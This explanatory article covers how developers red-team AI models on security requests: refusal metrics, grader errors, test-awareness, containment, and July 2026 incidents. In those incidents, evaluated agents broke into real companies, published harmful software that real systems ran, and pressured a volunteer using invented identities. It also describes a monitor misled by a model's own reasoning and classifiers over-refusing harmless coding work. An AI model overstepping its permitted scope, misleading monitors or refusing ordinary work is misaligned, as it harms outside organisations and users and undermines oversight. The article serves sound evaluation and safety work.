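|---|---|---|---|
| Security requests to a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview | 80.9% to 96.7% | 97.5% to 92.8% |
| Biology | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% to 91.1% | 91.7% to 98.9% |
| Biology | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 91.1% to 97.0% | 98.9% to 97.8% |

In each row, one rate improved and the other got worse. The trade was good for Astra, which gained about six points on safety and lost one on helpfulness. The benefit is less clear for Mythos Preview. If 200 of 1,000 requests to the coding agent were malicious, the change would prevent about 32 harmful answers and lose about 38 legitimate ones. If only 10 were malicious, it would prevent fewer than two harmful answers and lose about 47 legitimate ones. *Section 8*, from the same summary, notes that the earlier Claude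 models had failed on requests to create ransomware, so some of the improvement may have little to do with requests such as planning a route through a network.

Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in June 2026, when Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The later Mythos 5.1 refused fewer malicious requests than Mythos Preview but helped with more legitimate ones. If the test stayed the same, Anthropic seems to have moved back towards helping. All these comparisons are between whole models, so we can't tell from them what a particular change in training did.

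OpenAI publishes a safety score for security that doesn't count false refusals. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score rose from 0.985 to 0.997 on realistic agent tasks and fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on ordinary chats. OpenAI cautions that some high scores for another model, GPT-6 Luna, on its tests of disguised requests may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

A separate OpenAI test of defensive work fills part of the gap. On ordinary accounts, Astra did no better than Sol, and both completed about 8% of the tasks that imitated an attacker to test defences. With Daybreak Blue access, as it worked in September, Sol completed 66% and Astra 76.9%. Astra was also much harder to trick with disguised security requests. Its training may therefore have made it more resistant to intruders without making it less useful to approved testers, though Astra is more skilled and would probably have completed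 more of the tasks anyway.

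## Checking behaviour with red-team evaluation

After training a model to help with a segmentation plan but withhold an attack route through the network, a developer still has to check that it does both. The usual method is red-team evaluation, which means testing an AI model with difficult or adversarial requests to see how it behaves. (A security red team tests an organisation's defences instead.) For network maps, the test needs both legitimate and harmful requests, each with and without a claim of permission.

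### What to measure

The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers in a way that would advance an unauthorized attack. Testers should also measure how much each rate changes when they add an authorization claim without changing anything else in the request.

A single refusal rate doesn't show any of this. The four models in the table are invented. Each received 100 legitimate and 100 harmful requests, none claiming permission, and refused half of the 200. The last column shows the results when the harmful requests also claimed permission.

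| Model | Overall refusal rate | False refusals | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Led by vocabulary | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Credulous | 50% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

The indiscriminate model does no better than chance, and the model that reacts to alarming words does worse than chance. The credulous model looks as good as the careful one until someone claims to have permission.

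Counting refusals also treats a bare "no" the same as a reply that withholds the route but helps the user restrict access to the backup servers. Testers therefore need to score separately how useful the safe part of an answer is and how much the whole answer reveals. Anthropic found, for instance, that Claude Opus 5 rarely refused harmless requests but sometimes gave answers on sensitive subjects that were too long and detailed.

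The effect of a claim is the hardest of these to measure, because a model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. Suppose testers send 200 requests for a route, each with and without a claim, and the model helps with 32 when the claim is included and 20 when it isn't. If 12 answers changed from refusal to help and none changed the other way, chance would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 2,000 tests. But if 30 changed to help and 18 changed to refusal, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Testers should therefore publish the number of changes in each direction. They can also send the same requests twice to see how many answers change when the wording doesn't.

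### What the published figures cover

*CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta, proposed a false-refusal rate in 2024 so that developers could measure how many harmless requests a model turns away as it refuses more. Some developers now report a similar measure in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a coding agent refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. OpenAI's security scores for GPT-6 Astra (0.997 on agent tasks, 0.970 on chats) leave out false refusals. The nearest equivalent for Google's models is the outside test by Jones and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely refused any request, harmless or not.

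None of these figures measures the effect of a claim of permission. They also come from different requests and graders, so nobody can use them to rank the three companies.

A refusal rate also describes a particular product, because the same model can come with different filters and standing instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong security and biology safeguards and Mythos is for approved organisations. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

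*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that compares models, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Because Fable 5's filters can pass a blocked request to an older model, Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A grader who read only the final answers could miss that some came from the older model.

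False refusals can also lower a model's scores on ordinary tests, so evaluators may detect them without asking attack-related questions. After Anthropic added a security classifier and re-released Fable 5, the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor, which runs the test, attributes the drop to the classifier, which flags harmless coding requests more often. But evaluators can't tell from the score alone which requests the classifier stopped, and other changes to the model might account for part of the drop.

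A developer can change these rates without retraining anything. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around what its classifiers block, and widened it for Fable 5, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Testers should record the date and settings of each test, and repeat the test when the filters change.

SC Media reports that a public contest to break Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and only two attempts succeeded at a specific task. That result is encouraging, but the attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so many were probably automated or small variations on one another. Anthropic described the tasks in another of its Fable 5 tests as "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". This kind of contest also doesn't measure how often the safeguards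 block an engineer's harmless question.

### Deciding which answers are right

Before testers can count a model's errors, someone has to decide how it should have answered. Linder and colleagues asked security experts to rate requests and found that they disagreed about this. Companies' policies differ too. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the general version of Astra reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write demonstrations of them. That refusal is correct under OpenAI's policy, but *CyberDualEval* counts it as an error if the demonstration is low-risk.

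At least two experts should label each request separately, before they see any model's answer. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both say "refuse" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two experts each want to refuse half of the requests, they would agree on 50% by chance. Agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of 0.6, which is fairly good. If each wants to refuse 90%, chance agreement is 82%, so the same 80% gives a kappa of about −0.1, slightly worse than chance. The requests on which experts disagree are often the ones that matter most, so testers shouldn't just discard them. They can report them separately and show how the results would change under each expert's labels.

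#### Errors by the grader

Most large tests use another model to grade the answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and 10 of them would really help an attacker. A grader that catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would report about 39 failures, nearly four times the true number. When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, so people should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others.

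Graders can also accept a model's false claims. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for harmful actions, on the record of a run in which Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

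In a test of how authorization claims affect an assistant's answers, a grader that sees the claim may judge the answer more leniently, and the test would then miss the effect it is meant to detect. It is safest to hide the claim and ask the grader only whether the answer would help someone attack the network. Anthropic trusts its graders more for comparisons between conditions than for absolute rates, which is sensible as long as the grader makes the same errors in both conditions.

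### Long tasks and agents

A model that answers single messages well can still fail in a long conversation or while working as an agent. Developers increasingly test these cases separately. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra's greater resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards also holds in longer tasks.

An agent with a 0.1% chance of leaving the agreed scope at each action has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 actions, if the actions are independent. Readers therefore can't estimate the risk of a whole run from the rate per action unless the testers also publish how many actions a typical run contains.

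Agents also seem to lose track of instructions as they work. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of the replays when that message was the last thing it had read, but three turns after the message, it stopped in only 40%. A test that states the scope just before the critical decision would make this model look much safer than it would be an hour into a job.

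### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than the company can detect.

Security tests make this problem worse because practice attacks are normal in the field. In a September 2026 test, Anthropic gave models a simulated hacking exercise that they could complete only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so these rates don't measure how often the models would do the same to a real company. The test software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised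 the rates.

When testers make a practice network more realistic, they risk teaching the model that any realistic network may be a test. Anthropic suspects that its models may already lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because they spend so much of their training in simulations.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean result therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, the model would give about 90 harmful answers if intruders sent it 10,000 such requests.

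If a red-team evaluation finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is 1% for 300 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit for 300 trials rises to 1.25%.

The trials are often not independent. Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 sent 61 malicious requests ten times each, for 610 trials. If the model had refused every time, the upper limit on its true failure rate would have been about 0.5% if the repeats were independent, but nearly 5% if the model always gave the same answer to the same request. It actually failed to refuse 9.7% of the time. It may have answered about six of the requests every time, or it may have had about a one in ten chance of answering any of them. In the second case, somebody who sent the same request ten times would have about a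 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Publishing the results for each request would show which is closer to the truth.

In tests of how a model handles network maps, the number of different maps and tasks matters more than the number of conversations. Fifty invented networks, each with four requests, two versions of every request and three repeats, would produce 1,200 conversations. But if one map confuses the model, all 24 conversations about it may go wrong, so the testers should calculate their uncertainty from the 50 networks rather than from the 1,200 conversations.

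Small tests also miss differences between models. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 4% requires roughly 1,100 independent requests per model. Inconclusive comparisons can mislead, as Anthropic learned when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The version trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

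Repeating red-team tests does not cover situations that the testers left out. For example, before July 2026, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its scope.

### The July 2026 evaluation incidents

That situation had already happened by accident. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six runs, across three incidents.

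In each run, Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built them. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't complete the exercise and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of customer data. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that publishing it would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In the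 last run, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

None of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic halted its security evaluations on the day it began the review.

#### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, after studying the incidents further, Anthropic withdrew that view and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

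The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. Each result was easy to interpret correctly on its own, but the model interpreted it differently once it had a task to finish.

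The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping in the single original run was weak evidence of what it would usually do.

In August, Anthropic discovered an incident that its search had missed, in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems in January 2026. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. Nobody knows how many of the 141,006 runs presented Claude with both a dead end and an open connection, so dividing the number of harmful runs by that total would give a tiny rate that could be falsely reassuring.

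#### An honest brief can be wrong

The mistake about scope in Claude's case involved no lie, and a user with a network map can make the same kind of mistake. For example, the user might describe a group of machines as an isolated lab when one of them still connects to a supplier. Even an assistant that could detect every lie would get this case wrong if it ignored the supplier's name on the map. Testers should therefore include requests in which the user is honest but the map contradicts the stated scope. The assistant should stop and ask before touching the doubtful machine.

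Opus 4.7 responded much more to evidence about permission than to evidence that its target was real. In Anthropic's replays, it tried to use the real company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the figure at about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of that was reading rather than attacking. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. But most organisations won't have posted a notice for an intruding agent to find, so a model that stops only when it sees one will often continue when it shouldn't.

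### Containment and a way to stop

Evaluators can prevent most of this with ordinary precautions. They should block outside connections at the network level and check the block before each test, since telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't cut the connection. They should also check that no real company shares a fictional company's name, and use the domain names and IP addresses that standards bodies reserve for examples. A person, or a monitor that can halt the run, should watch the agent while it works.

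The brief should list the permitted systems and tell the model to stop and report if what it finds contradicts that list. The model also needs a working command for ending the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to end it seven more times and eventually broke into somebody else's machine. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a way to end the task without a penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of finding that its target had disappeared.

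Offering a model an easy way to stop makes a test safer but also changes the test. A model that stops when given this option may still carry on in a real job that doesn't offer it, so testers need versions of the exercise with and without the offer. Both must run inside a contained network.

Product safeguards are another possible layer of protection, but evaluators often switch them off to test the model's own behaviour. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents from its July report. However, the classifiers triggered during the opening instructions, probably because those described an attack exercise, so they would have blocked a properly contained exercise just as quickly. The result is good for public safety, but it doesn't show that the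 classifiers can distinguish a permitted target from a forbidden one.

#### A second case in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

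AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' classifiers. It had not told them to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The 21% figure is a shaky estimate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. The institute now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, require a reason for any internet access and check that each exercise has a permitted solution. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which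 responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely.

### What outside testers add

Developers choose what to measure and publish, so outside testers are a useful check. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for several companies under voluntary agreements. They know things about national security threats that a company may not.

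How much red-teamers can find depends on their access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its safeguards, internal documents about them and models with different levels of protection, including none. Comparing an unprotected model with a protected one shows whether a good result comes from the model's own judgement or from the filters. Anthropic also shared its list of prohibited requests, so the testers could tell a failure from an answer the company had meant to allow, which testers with only the public product often have to guess.

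Much of this outside work measures ability rather than judgement. Whether a model succeeds or fails at breaking into a practice network doesn't show whether it would refuse a request to do so. AISI also warns that practice networks without active defences are becoming too easy for the tests to distinguish between the strongest models, and it plans to add monitoring and simulated incident response. For the network map, testers would have to measure separately whether a model can work out a route and whether it gives that route to the wrong person.

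Private companies such as Irregular build many of the environments that developers use. Developers get a wider range of exercises than they would create alone, but because responsibility is divided, each side can assume that the other has checked the internet connection, as happened before the July incidents. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without security safeguards.

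Somebody independent also has to investigate when a test goes wrong. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI also intends to have its own incident reviewed by METR.

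Anthropic has made some of the missing tests routine. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Mythos 5.2 system card covers impossible tasks, escapes from a test environment and publishing harmful software on public sites. With fairly little effort, a developer could add a network map to such a test suite, including one machine that plainly belongs to somebody else and a user who sincerely believes otherwise.
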